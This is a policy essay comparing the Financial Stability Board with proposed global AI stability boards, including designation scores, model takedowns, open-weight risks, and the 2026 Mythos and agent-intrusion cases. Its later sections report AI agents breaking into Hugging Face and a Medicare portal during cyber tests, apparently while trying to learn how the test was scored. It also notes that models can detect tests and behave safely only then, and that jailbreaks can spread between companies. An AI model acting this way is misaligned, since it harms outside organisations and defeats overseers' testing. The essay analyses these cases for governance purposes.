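On 2 December, a week after the FSB published its list, the Bank of Spain confirmed that Santander would need 1% of extra capital in 2028. This decision, not the list, binds Santander. The Bank of Spain sets a separate requirement for banks that matter to the Spanish economy, and Santander must meet the higher of the two. For 2027 the Spanish requirement is 1.25%, so the international one does not change how much capital Santander must hold that year.

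Besides holding extra capital, a designated bank must meet the total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) standard, prepare for an orderly failure, and meet supervisors' stricter expectations on matters such as risk management and data, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Senior regulators from the main countries where the bank operates meet as a crisis management group to review whether they could wind it up.

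The scoring method is slow: a higher requirement based on end-2025 data takes effect only in January 2028. Because it uses shares, it also compares banks with one another without measuring how risky they are as a group. If every large bank in the sample doubled in size, none of their scores would change. In March 2026, the Basel Committee's overseers endorsed a review of the method's operation and transparency, but not of its basic design, according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

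Naming individual firms has not suited insurance. The FSB started a similar list of insurers in 2013, suspended it from 2020 and abandoned it in 2022. It now relies on a framework for assessing risk across the whole sector, although supervisors still watch for risks that build up at a single insurer.

### How well it has worked

Skinner thinks the FSB and the other financial standard-setters have coordinated principles and ideas relatively well, and that most advanced economies have been diligent in implementing the Basel Committee's standards. Soft law also lets the standard-setters adapt faster than a treaty organisation could. But she finds the effect of the FSB's early-warning work hard to judge.

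Her main objection is that the FSB lacks democratic accountability. The officials who agree on its standards are unelected, but those standards often end up in national law and can cost banks a great deal. Countries have a partial check because the standards need national rules to take effect. American regulators proposed their version of the latest bank capital standards in 2023, met strong opposition and had to start again. But a country can also use this check to delay a standard that its own officials helped to write, so this form of accountability makes the FSB less reliable.

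Skinner also criticises the FSB for its secrecy. The FSB consults the public, but outsiders have difficulty finding out who sits in its working groups and what interests those members have. She warns that this makes it easy for special interests to take over the process, known as regulatory capture, but gives no example of this happening at the FSB.

Microsoft, which published her study, has a stake in the subject because an AI body modelled on the FSB would have to deal with the company. Her warning about capture hardly serves Microsoft's interests. Her argument that stricter standards raise more doubts about the legitimacy of soft law is more convenient for a company that might have to follow such standards. Who published the study doesn't determine whether either point is right, and the FSB's own findings support some of what she says about the limits of soft law.

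Those findings come from a review that the FSB began in 2025 at the request of South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, led it. The FSB described him as an external chair, but he had once chaired the FSB, and the officials who helped him came from its Plenary. His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), also drew on previously published monitoring. The review was therefore largely a self-assessment, though a fairly critical one.

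Quarles found that members had nearly finished reforming the market for derivatives that firms trade directly with one another, and had adopted most of the 2010 bank standards. He credited the newer bank standards with helping to prevent a worse crisis in 2023. That is plausible, since banks had more capital than in 2008, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the reforms.

Quarles also described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Members had generally carried out the reforms agreed soon after the crash, but later ones lagged. He thought the memory of the crisis may have spurred the early work, and that the pandemic may have delayed some of the rest. Many countries still lacked arrangements to fund a failing bank or the legal powers to wind one up. Progress was also uneven on money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank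 accounts but can face a sudden rush of withdrawals.

The longest delay was to Basel III, the Basel Committee's main response to the crash. The Committee published the first part in 2010 and the last in 2017, which members were supposed to apply from January 2023. When Quarles reported in October 2025, Britain planned to apply it from the start of 2027, and the United States had no date. He expected the whole process to take nearly 20 years and saw no reason to think future banking reforms would be quicker.

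By March 2026, about 75% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards or were about to. That figure understates the gap because it counts every jurisdiction equally. The remaining members included the United States, where regulators published their new proposal that month. Eight of the 29 banks on the 2026 list are American, including the one with the highest score. A US delay also makes other governments less willing to go first, because their banks would have to compete with American banks that face looser rules.

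In response, Bailey (2025) told G20 finance ministers in an October 2025 letter that the FSB would spend less effort on writing new policy and more on monitoring and helping members with what they had already agreed. The second phase of Quarles's review was meant to recommend improvements to that monitoring, and the FSB published its 2026 report in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026). Better monitoring could make delays more embarrassing but could not make a member act, and Quarles himself accepted that each jurisdiction should decide when and how to implement the standards.

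## The Geotechnology Stability Board and the limits of the banking comparison

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the FSB's AI counterpart, the Geotechnology Stability Board, to have more authority than the FSB, including the power to take a dangerous AI model off the internet.

### What the board would do

The first part of the Geotechnology Stability Board's job, taken directly from the Financial Stability Board, is to look for weaknesses, coordinate how authorities respond to them, and prevent or contain crises.

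In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman also argued that a single, direct line between the board and the largest technology firms would help with both enforcement and crisis management. The board would stop those firms from using regulatory arbitrage or "hiding behind corporate domiciles", for instance by moving a research unit to a country with weak rules. It would leave start-ups largely alone. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that its authority would come from government support, but they did not explain what the board could do to a company that ignored it.

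The board's last task is to govern open-weight models, which Bremmer and Suleyman thought nobody was responsible for. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous model, the board must have the authority and ability to take it down, or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that this would mean some online censorship.

Eurasia Group's brief gives the board's purpose as protecting geopolitical stability from rapid AI-driven change. That goal is vaguer than financial stability. Regulators broadly agree that something has gone wrong when banks stop paying their depositors. But if AI gave one country a large military advantage, its rivals would call that destabilising even if its own government called it security. Officials from both sides could probably work together on an AI-designed disease or a collapsing power grid. It is hard to see what they could do about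 a shift in military power, which is arguably the bigger threat to geopolitical stability.

### An earlier board for digital technology

Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, had proposed a similar board in 2019. In The Irish Times' *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, he compared Google, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon to the few global banks that dominated finance before the crash, because outsiders could not see how they operated. He called for a Digital Stability Board with a mandate from world leaders. He was mainly concerned with disinformation, privacy and the misuse of personal data, and AI was one subject among several.

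Fay and Medhora (2021) set out the board's design in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, a paper for the think tanks that advise the G20. The board would coordinate standards for data, AI and online platforms, and check whether countries and companies followed them. It would also assess risks in the digital economy, test new kinds of regulation on a small scale, and share what it learned with other organisations. They suggested starting with a working group on technical standards, because these are often written into law later.

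| | Digital Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Global governance of big data, AI and digital platforms | Geopolitical stability during rapid AI-driven change |
| Participants | Governments, regulators, standard-setters, civil society and the platforms | Technical officials, with support from national regulators and standard-setters, and a direct line to large technology firms |
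| Reports to | The G20 | Not specified |
| Main powers | Coordinate standards, review countries and platforms, examine platform data and algorithms | Assess weaknesses, coordinate crisis responses, remove dangerous open-weight models |
| National differences | Allowed, to reflect different values | Hard to reconcile with rules that leave no gaps |

The Digital Stability Board would have had more insight into companies than the Geotechnology Stability Board. Fay and Medhora wanted it to have access to platforms' data and algorithms. They expected the platforms to resist, but saw no difference in principle between this and the access regulators already have to banks and drug companies. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted regulators to have access to key AI models, but did not assign that access to their board.

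Fay and Medhora may have been too optimistic about the FSB as a model. They dismissed its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, as a "talk shop" because nothing compelled countries to act on its recommendations, but the FSB has the same weakness. They also credited the FSB's success partly to transparent meetings that include civil society, whereas Skinner, in Microsoft's volume, found its inner workings opaque.

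The G20 had still not taken up the idea more than a year later, when CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022), a report by a Brussels think tank, recommended that it establish a Digital Stability Board. This version of the board would monitor business practices and new technology and outline policy options. The project's leaders, who included Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, wanted countries' digital rules to converge where possible and coexist where they had good reasons to differ. Coexistence is a sensible goal for privacy law, but it would be much less reassuring as a rule for models that could help someone make a weapon.

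### Where banks are a good model

AI resembles banking in some important ways. A few large companies build the leading models and sell them across borders, and a growing number of organisations depend on these models. When many organisations rely on the same supplier, a problem at that supplier can affect them all.

The FSB has already warned of this risk within finance. In October 2025 it said that institutions may start to behave like a herd if too many of them use the same AI models and specialised hardware (Insurance Journal, 2025). Banks that rely on the same model to judge risk could all decide to sell the same asset on the same day. Each would be acting on analysis that looked careful, much as prudent banks did in 2008.

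A shared model also becomes a more valuable target for attackers as more organisations use it, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Suppose an attack on a security model costs $50 million to develop and would yield $1 million from each bank that uses the model. The attack would lose money if 49 banks used the model but make a profit if 51 did, putting all of them in danger. The last bank to join would not pay for the risk it brought to the others. The paper therefore proposes caps on concentration and a charge that rises with it, similar to the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. EU and British rules on suppliers to the financial sector require an assessment of such concentration, but the paper argues that assessment alone is too weak.

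Problems can also spread between AI companies that have no business with each other. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak found in one company's system may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Problems usually spread between banks through loans, falling prices or panic, but they can spread between AI companies just because their products are similar.

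*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the duties of systemically important banks as a model for obligations that grow with an AI company's importance. It also suggests supporting new competitors so that society depends less on a few firms. These two remedies work well together against over-dependence, but each new developer is another place from which a dangerous model could leak. A board worried about both problems would have to decide which was worse.

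### The missing supervisors and reports

The FSB's members can give banks orders in their regular jobs. The Basel Committee was able to start in 1974, 35 years before the FSB, because its members already supervised banks and wanted to close the gaps between their systems. Many officials who might sit on an AI board have no comparable power over AI developers.

Mehta wants companies and outside testers to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to groups of experts who had agreed in advance on how to respond. In the United States, he would give the coordinator's role to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither can require a company to report an incident. This is a large gap, so he proposes starting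 with a voluntary pilot and seeking a law later.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Mehta points out that systems developers build only for their own use still fall largely outside any formal regime, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A bank regulator would be in a similar position if banks had to report on their branches but not on their trading floors.

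Even if developers had reporting duties, AI supervisors would have less information than bank supervisors do. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes financial markets as having relatively well-defined limits of capital and regulation, and AI systems as more opaque, with outputs that can change the conditions they respond to. A bank can report how much it has lent and to whom, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do until someone tries it.

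### Is there an AI version of bank capital?

Capital is useful because it can absorb a loss from almost any cause. If a bank with $15 billion of extra capital loses $10 billion, the capital covers the loss even if the supervisor did not predict whether it would come from property, fraud or a war. Supervisors can also compare losses with capital because both are measured in money.

Mehta proposes three measures that would together do a similar job for AI. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

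ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A measures its autonomy and R its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with C = 10^26 operations, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 has a score of 4 × 10^25. If the developer cuts it off from nearly all outside systems, R might fall to 0.01 and the score to 8 × 10^23, 50 times lower. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for the most capable models, because a developer can connect an isolated model to other systems very quickly.

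The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, a thousand hours by a fully independent team would count as 1,000 with full access to the model's internals (a weight of 1), but as 200 with access only through the public interface (a weight of 0.2). Companies would therefore have a good incentive to let testers see more, since the same team's work could score five times as high.

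The third is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. It is probably the easiest to game, because some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves safely only during tests could score close to 1.

The first measure shares a flaw with the FSB's bank scores. A and R compare each model with the industry's leader, so neither would change if every developer doubled the autonomy and reach of its models. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for regulating the whole sector, but a regulator with that job most needs to notice when all developers become riskier together. He partly compensates with separate triggers that tighten controls at once if a model crosses a danger threshold the regulator announced in advance.

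A poor score on these measures would lead to stricter controls, such as isolating the model from networks, limiting its tools, slowing its release or ordering more audits. Mehta calls these controls buffers, but they are closer to a cap on how much a bank may lend than to the capital it keeps to absorb losses. They make an accident less likely or limit how far it can spread. If a model gets past them, nothing is left to absorb the harm. Insurance could compensate some of the victims, but it couldn't undo a pandemic.

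Mehta also borrows the idea of tightening rules during a boom. Regulators would watch how fast the leading companies' combined ECAR was rising, together with results on standard tests, and demand stronger controls during a surge. They would adjust these controls over weeks or a few quarters, whereas changes in a large bank's surcharge can take two years. By design, the rule would restrain companies most when they were racing hardest. A government would therefore hesitate to apply it alone, since foreign competitors could keep going.

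### Which AI companies would be on the list?

The FSB's list of important banks rests on five indicators, and each has a plausible AI counterpart.

| Bank indicator | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power for training and running models | A poor guide to what the models can do |
| Connections with other firms | Services that run on the company's models | Customers may not know which model a supplier uses |
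| Difficulty of replacement | Time and effort needed to switch to another model | No standard score |
| Complexity | Models' autonomy and access to outside tools | Varies from one use to another |
| Activity across borders | Countries whose essential services rely on the models | No reliable records for downloaded models |

Progress on the third row would also help financial regulators. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on firms' dependence on AI in Britain and Europe, suggests a score for the effort and time needed to replace an AI system, but leaves developing it for later.

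All five counterparts would mainly measure the harm to others if a company's models stopped working. A list based on them would be useful, because a long outage at a leading developer could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at once, but it would miss some of the companies that Bremmer and Suleyman had most reason to worry about.

A bank harms others mainly by failing, but an AI model can do harm while working exactly as its user wants. Suppose one company has a 30% share on every indicator and another has 1%, but the smaller company publishes an open-weight model that is unusually good at helping people design pathogens. The bank method would still score them at 30% and 1%, so the smaller company would not make the list.

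The list would therefore need a test of dangerous abilities with a fixed threshold, instead of one based on market share. Mehta's version, which he calls Systemically Important AI Institutions, partly meets this need. It would include companies whose failure or compromise would be a problem for the whole sector because of their capabilities, computing power or place in other organisations' systems.

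### Finance and politics

Eurasia Group claimed that the financial system is governed largely above normal politics and geopolitics. This is partly true. The FSB's current list includes five Chinese banks and eight American ones, all scored by the same method, even though the two governments are in a long dispute over trade and technology.

Governments cooperate in finance when it suits them. The United States has delayed the last of the bank standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, and its rules for designating financial firms as systemically important change with the administration. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened these rules in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026. Fay and Medhora, who admire the Financial Stability Board (FSB), say it pushed reforms through against powerful national and corporate interests.

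The United States and China also have more reason to cooperate on finance than on AI. A banking collapse in either country would hurt the other, and neither gains much by having weaker banks. But many officials in both countries believe that a lead in AI is worth a great deal. If a stability board asked the leading country to slow down, that country would have to give up something its rival wanted.

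The FSB may also avoid political pressure because few people have heard of it. Skinner observes that legislators occasionally notice how unelected officials agree on financial standards, and that this attention is unwelcome. An international board that took software off the internet would attract legislators' attention as soon as it issued its first order.

### Ordering a model's removal

The power to remove models goes well beyond the FSB's powers. A national authority may be able to close a failing bank, but the FSB can't order it to. Governments would have to sign a treaty or pass laws requiring their officials to obey before the new board could give such orders.

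The board's power to direct national authorities to take down a model is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because Bremmer and Suleyman insisted that states should always keep a final veto over policy decisions. One solution would be for governments to agree on general rules and leave individual cases to the board. Bremmer and Suleyman did not say who would decide that a model was "extremely dangerous", or whether its developer could appeal.

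A weaker arrangement would be closer to how the FSB works. The board would define the kinds of models that hosts must remove, each country would give one of its own authorities the power to order their removal, and the members would review one another's performance. This could work without a treaty, but it might be slow. The FSB published its standard on banks' loss-absorbing debt in 2015, and the phase-in did not begin until 2019.

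Suppose such a power existed and worked well. On Monday morning, someone anonymously uploads a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters to a popular hosting site. A user with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in about two and a quarter hours. A model with 30 billion parameters would take four minutes.

By Tuesday, other sites have copies. Some users share the model with each other, and others compress it to run on cheaper machines or retrain it for new purposes. The altered versions are different files, so a filter that looks for the original will miss them. On Thursday, researchers report that the model gives usable instructions for attacking water systems. The board's experts need several days to confirm this, and the order goes out the following week.

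The large hosting sites comply within hours. If 2,000 people have downloaded the model by then, even if the authorities get 99% of them to delete it, 20 people still have copies they can upload again. Governments have much more control over a model that runs only on its developer's servers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 showed that Washington could have the most powerful models switched off overnight.

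An order that late could still do some good. Most people look for models on a few well-known sites, so removing this one would keep it from people who are just curious and from many would-be criminals with little technical skill. Respectable companies would stop building products on it. Cloud providers could refuse to run it, which matters for a model that needs an expensive server, but much less for one that runs on a laptop. Water system operators would know what to prepare for. However, attackers would learn which model to look for from an official announcement that it is extremely dangerous.

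The order is most useful against a lone attacker who starts looking a month later. A state-backed group will have saved a copy on the first day, and a competent criminal gang probably will have too.

Bremmer and Suleyman had two further ideas for the United States and China. One was to build limits into open-weight models so that they would give less help with chemical or biological weapons. This might slow down an ordinary user, but anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to weaken the limits. The other was to cooperate in using "interventionist cybertools" against the spread of dangerous systems, a term they did not explain. If it means breaking into computers to delete copies of these systems, many of those computers would be in third countries, whose governments might see the break-ins as an attack.

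### How far behind are open models?

When a leading closed model appears, governments have time to prepare before an open model can do the same things. If a closed model turns out to be good at finding flaws in power-station software, engineers can fix those flaws before everyone has such a model. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman expected open models to be two or three years behind.

It now looks shorter. In July 2026, TechCentral described the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, both known for open-weight models, as approaching the abilities of the leading systems. That is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement, and a model can match the leaders on popular tests while trailing them on harder work.

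The trend in software tasks that the UN panel cited illustrates the effect of a shorter gap. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four to seven months, a closed model with a two-year lead can handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as an open one can. With a six-month lead, it can handle tasks only about two or three times as long. An open model that close behind would be able to do much of what had worried people about the closed one, and the engineers would have had half a year to prepare.

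Supporters of open models do not regard a short gap as bad news. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. If only a few companies have the best tools for finding software flaws, most defenders must pay for access or go without. Researchers can also study an open model without its developer's permission. And a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it even if a foreign government has the leading closed models switched off.

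The main argument for control is that nobody can take back an open model once it is released. If a company finds a serious flaw in a closed model, it can change the model for every user at once. It can also watch for misuse and block accounts. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep it.

Both sides are right about some risks. Wide access helps defenders a lot when they can repair a weakness faster than attackers can exploit it, as they often can with software. It helps little when the defence takes years, as it might if they need to develop a new vaccine and build the factories to make it. That suggests leaving most open models alone and setting strict limits on a few abilities, above all in biology.

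The Geotechnology Stability Board would find the choice difficult because its two main duties conflict. Open models give customers alternatives, so the board should welcome them to reduce society's dependence on a few important companies. But it should restrict the most capable ones to limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Later proposals

Several proposals between 2024 and 2026 took up parts of the idea, but most moved away from a new global board modeled on the FSB. Microsoft's 2024 volume listed managing emerging risks to global stability, which it associated with the FSB, as one of the functions AI governance needs. In the foreword, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argued that choosing the right functions mattered more than choosing one institution to imitate.

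Mehta's 2026 design is much closer to bank regulation. Like the Basel Committee's arrangement, it combines shared standards with a separate authority in each country. It concentrates on models that companies use internally. Its controls would apply before release, so it does not depend on anyone being able to take a model off the internet.

Bailey, the FSB's chair, made a similar request of governments in his August 2026 letter to G20 finance officials. According to the FSB's summary (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models. He also wanted financial institutions to be able to recover from attacks and to make sure their critical suppliers were resilient.

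Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and now runs Google DeepMind, based his July 2026 proposal on a different financial body. He called for an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street firms under government oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, for tests of their capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Models could later have to pass these tests to enter the US market. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

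This moves the intervention to before anyone has a copy of the model, when it can do the most good. It also relies on access to the large US market instead of a global board's authority, and a company that wants American customers would take that seriously. TechCentral reported that Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A developer that gives its model away on a foreign website may not care about the US market, and Americans could still download the model.

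Other company leaders wanted different institutions. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an international forum led by the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration.

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body that would set industry-wide standards for containing AI systems. It would also keep a public register of serious safety incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They thought companies' voluntary promises were insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thought the recent incidents pointed mainly to engineering mistakes and not to a threat to humanity's existence. His objection is weaker against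 a register than against the scientists' broader warnings, since aviation authorities also investigate engineering mistakes.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want to go further. They have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, with compulsory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The article, by a former G20 negotiator and OECD chief of staff, argues that governments can create such bodies quickly when they decide what needs doing. Its examples include the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering.

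The task force is in some ways a better comparison for open-weight models than the FSB, because it pursues one kind of harm wherever it occurs instead of supervising one kind of company. But Skinner writes that it has had more trouble than the Basel Committee getting countries to comply, partly because money laundering happens in many more places than those where large international banks are based, and governments differ widely in their ability and willingness to stop it.

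## Two tests in 2026: the Mythos model and the agent intrusions

Two events in 2026 called for much of the work that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a Geotechnology Stability Board to do. In April, the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight) got into other organisations' systems, including a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The board does not exist, so any claim about what it would have changed is an inference, but the dates show where information was slow to reach the people who needed it.

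### How the FSB responded to Mythos

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser", according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. Financial regulators worried that attackers with a similar tool would find weaknesses faster than banks could repair them. Banks could use Mythos to find the weaknesses first, but few organisations had access to it, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute it further.

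The FSB started gathering information from its members in April. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, promised to share what the FSB learned "so that everybody is working with the right information" (Claims Journal, *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*). FSB representatives discussed Mythos that week, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to it. Macklem did not think there was an immediate crisis, but his officials still had to judge how serious the threat was compared with others, such as private credit and the global energy crisis.

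Reuters reported on 18 May, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic was set to brief the FSB's member finance ministries and central banks at Bailey's request. The briefing would cover the weaknesses that Mythos had identified in the global financial system. An FSB spokesperson welcomed engagement with Anthropic "and other firms".

On 10 June, the FSB published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Most concern a firm's own use of AI, including who answers for it, how good the data are, and when a person must check the result. Two bear more directly on Mythos. One is to include AI-driven attacks in a firm's security tests and exercises, and the other is to manage the risks of relying on outside AI suppliers, including the risk that too many firms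 depend on the same few.

The Financial Stability Board said it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models such as Mythos, although some would help. It called them a "menu" and said it did not intend to create an international standard. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, still expected the practices to influence supervisors, because they bring together what the main financial regulators were already starting to ask for.

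According to the case studies in the consultation report, banks often cannot find out how a supplier trained its model or what the supplier does with their data, a difficulty that an AI stability board would also face. Banks are still legally accountable for the results, even if they did not build the tool. A supervisor can tell a bank to demand better terms, but that is an indirect way to get information from an AI company.

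Bailey gave his strongest warning in a letter he sent to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. The FSB published it on 31 August, as the G20 officials began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence in the whole financial system, especially because so many firms rely on a few technology suppliers. He wanted the safe release and deployment of models "on a global basis" to be a priority. Phoebe Seers of Reuters, who also reported on the letter, wrote that many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models.

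Bailey added that differences between countries' laws, cyber defences and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". This is close to Bremmer and Suleyman's principle of impermeability, but his reason was narrower. Banks in different countries are so closely connected that an attack on a poorly defended one can hurt the others.

Bailey also asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or at a supplier they share, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. A bank that plans only for an attack on itself may assume it can borrow staff, systems or cash from others, but that assumption fails if the others are under attack at the same time.

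The second AI risk in the letter was that investors were borrowing more to buy shares at a time of high prices and optimism about AI. If prices fell, they might have to sell quickly and make the fall worse. The FSB has watched for this kind of danger since its creation, so a separate AI board would probably add little to its analysis.

### From August to December

On 12 October, the FSB published another letter from Bailey ahead of a G20 finance meeting in Bangkok. The letter again listed AI among the risks to the financial system and introduced the final version of the 12 practices. The FSB said the safe adoption of AI across the financial system would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027, according to its announcement as reproduced in Basar (2026), *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

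The final practices came out on 15 October and were stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should decide in advance when an agent must ask for human approval, and should supervise it more intensively where the risk is higher. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and instead advised that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The old wording could have encouraged a manager to give an agent an instruction that a human employee would have understood but the agent might misinterpret.

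By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. CNA mentioned the attack as background, but the FSB attributed the changes to comments on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms, and the distinct risks that agents bring. The final report acknowledges that highly autonomous agents "may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The report also counts avoiding AI as a risk, because a bank that doesn't use it may be worse at detecting attacks.

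The FSB plans to monitor developments and update the practices as necessary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). This is sensible work for financial regulators, but it deals with how banks use AI, whereas Bailey's main request in August was about how AI companies release it.

### What the FSB could not decide

The FSB could use its existing powers to collect information about Mythos, ask Anthropic for a briefing and warn the G20, but it had no mandate to test the model or decide who should have it.

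Anthropic and the US government decided who had access, and at one point the administration restricted the model to US nationals, according to Seers. Other countries' central banks could explain why they needed access but could not insist on it. In August the FSB (2026) was still considering what it could do about the risks from frontier models "within its mandate and expertise".

A board in regular contact with the leading developers would probably have heard about Mythos sooner. The briefing that Bailey requested was still only planned on 18 May, at least two and a half weeks after Anthropic unveiled the model. Through such contact, the company could have briefed officials before its announcement. That might have given banks a little more time to prepare, though they still would not have had access to the model.

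Shared assessment would probably have mattered more, especially for countries whose own experts could not examine Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute runs cybersecurity evaluations of advanced models, and a board could have shared findings from such government testers. The testers would still have needed the developer or a national government to give them access.

A board would also face limits on what it could safely share. Suppose the model finds a flaw in payment software that 40 banks use, and only one of those banks has access to the model. That bank can protect itself the same day. The other 39 must wait for the software's maker, which might need a month to produce a fix. If the board warns them, they can take precautions during that month. But every extra person who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely, and after a leak, attackers would know where to look.

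This problem is worse at the FSB because its members include China and Russia. Washington would probably not let an American company describe unrepaired flaws to officials from either country. A smaller group could receive more detail, but the countries left out would have good reason to distrust its advice. A global board might therefore have to limit itself to general findings, such as which kinds of system are most exposed and how quickly banks should expect to make repairs. Bailey already gave this kind of advice in his letter when he told firms to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching.

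### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

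OpenAI investigated, as did two outside organisations: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. All three published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

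The Medicare intrusion happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal in June. The company learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learns of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face to the public | 10 September, by OpenAI to the Australian government |
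| Time from intrusion to disclosure | 3 to 5 days | 72 to 101 days, depending on the date in June |

Bailey addressed his August letter to G20 finance ministers, including Australia's. When the FSB published the letter, OpenAI already knew that its agents had been in an Australian government system, but it did not tell the government until ten days later.

Martin writes that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all led to unauthorised activity against outsiders' systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Because the AI Security Institute is a government body, its case suggests that moving tests from companies to governments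 would not by itself solve the problem.

### What incident reporting could have changed

Incident reporting would probably have helped Australia more than any other function proposed for a stability board. If the law had required OpenAI to notify a government within 72 hours of learning that its agents had entered that government's systems, Australia would have heard between 7 and 37 days earlier, depending on when in August the company found out.

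Such a reporting deadline would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to learn of the access, which was at least a month. Shortening that delay would require rules on how developers monitor their agents and how long they keep the records.

Reports are also more useful if someone compares them. After the Hugging Face attack, a board could have asked every leading developer to search its records for similar cases, and governments to check their own systems. That might have uncovered the Medicare access in July. But this is far from certain, because OpenAI had good reason to do the same search without being asked and still did not learn of the access until August.

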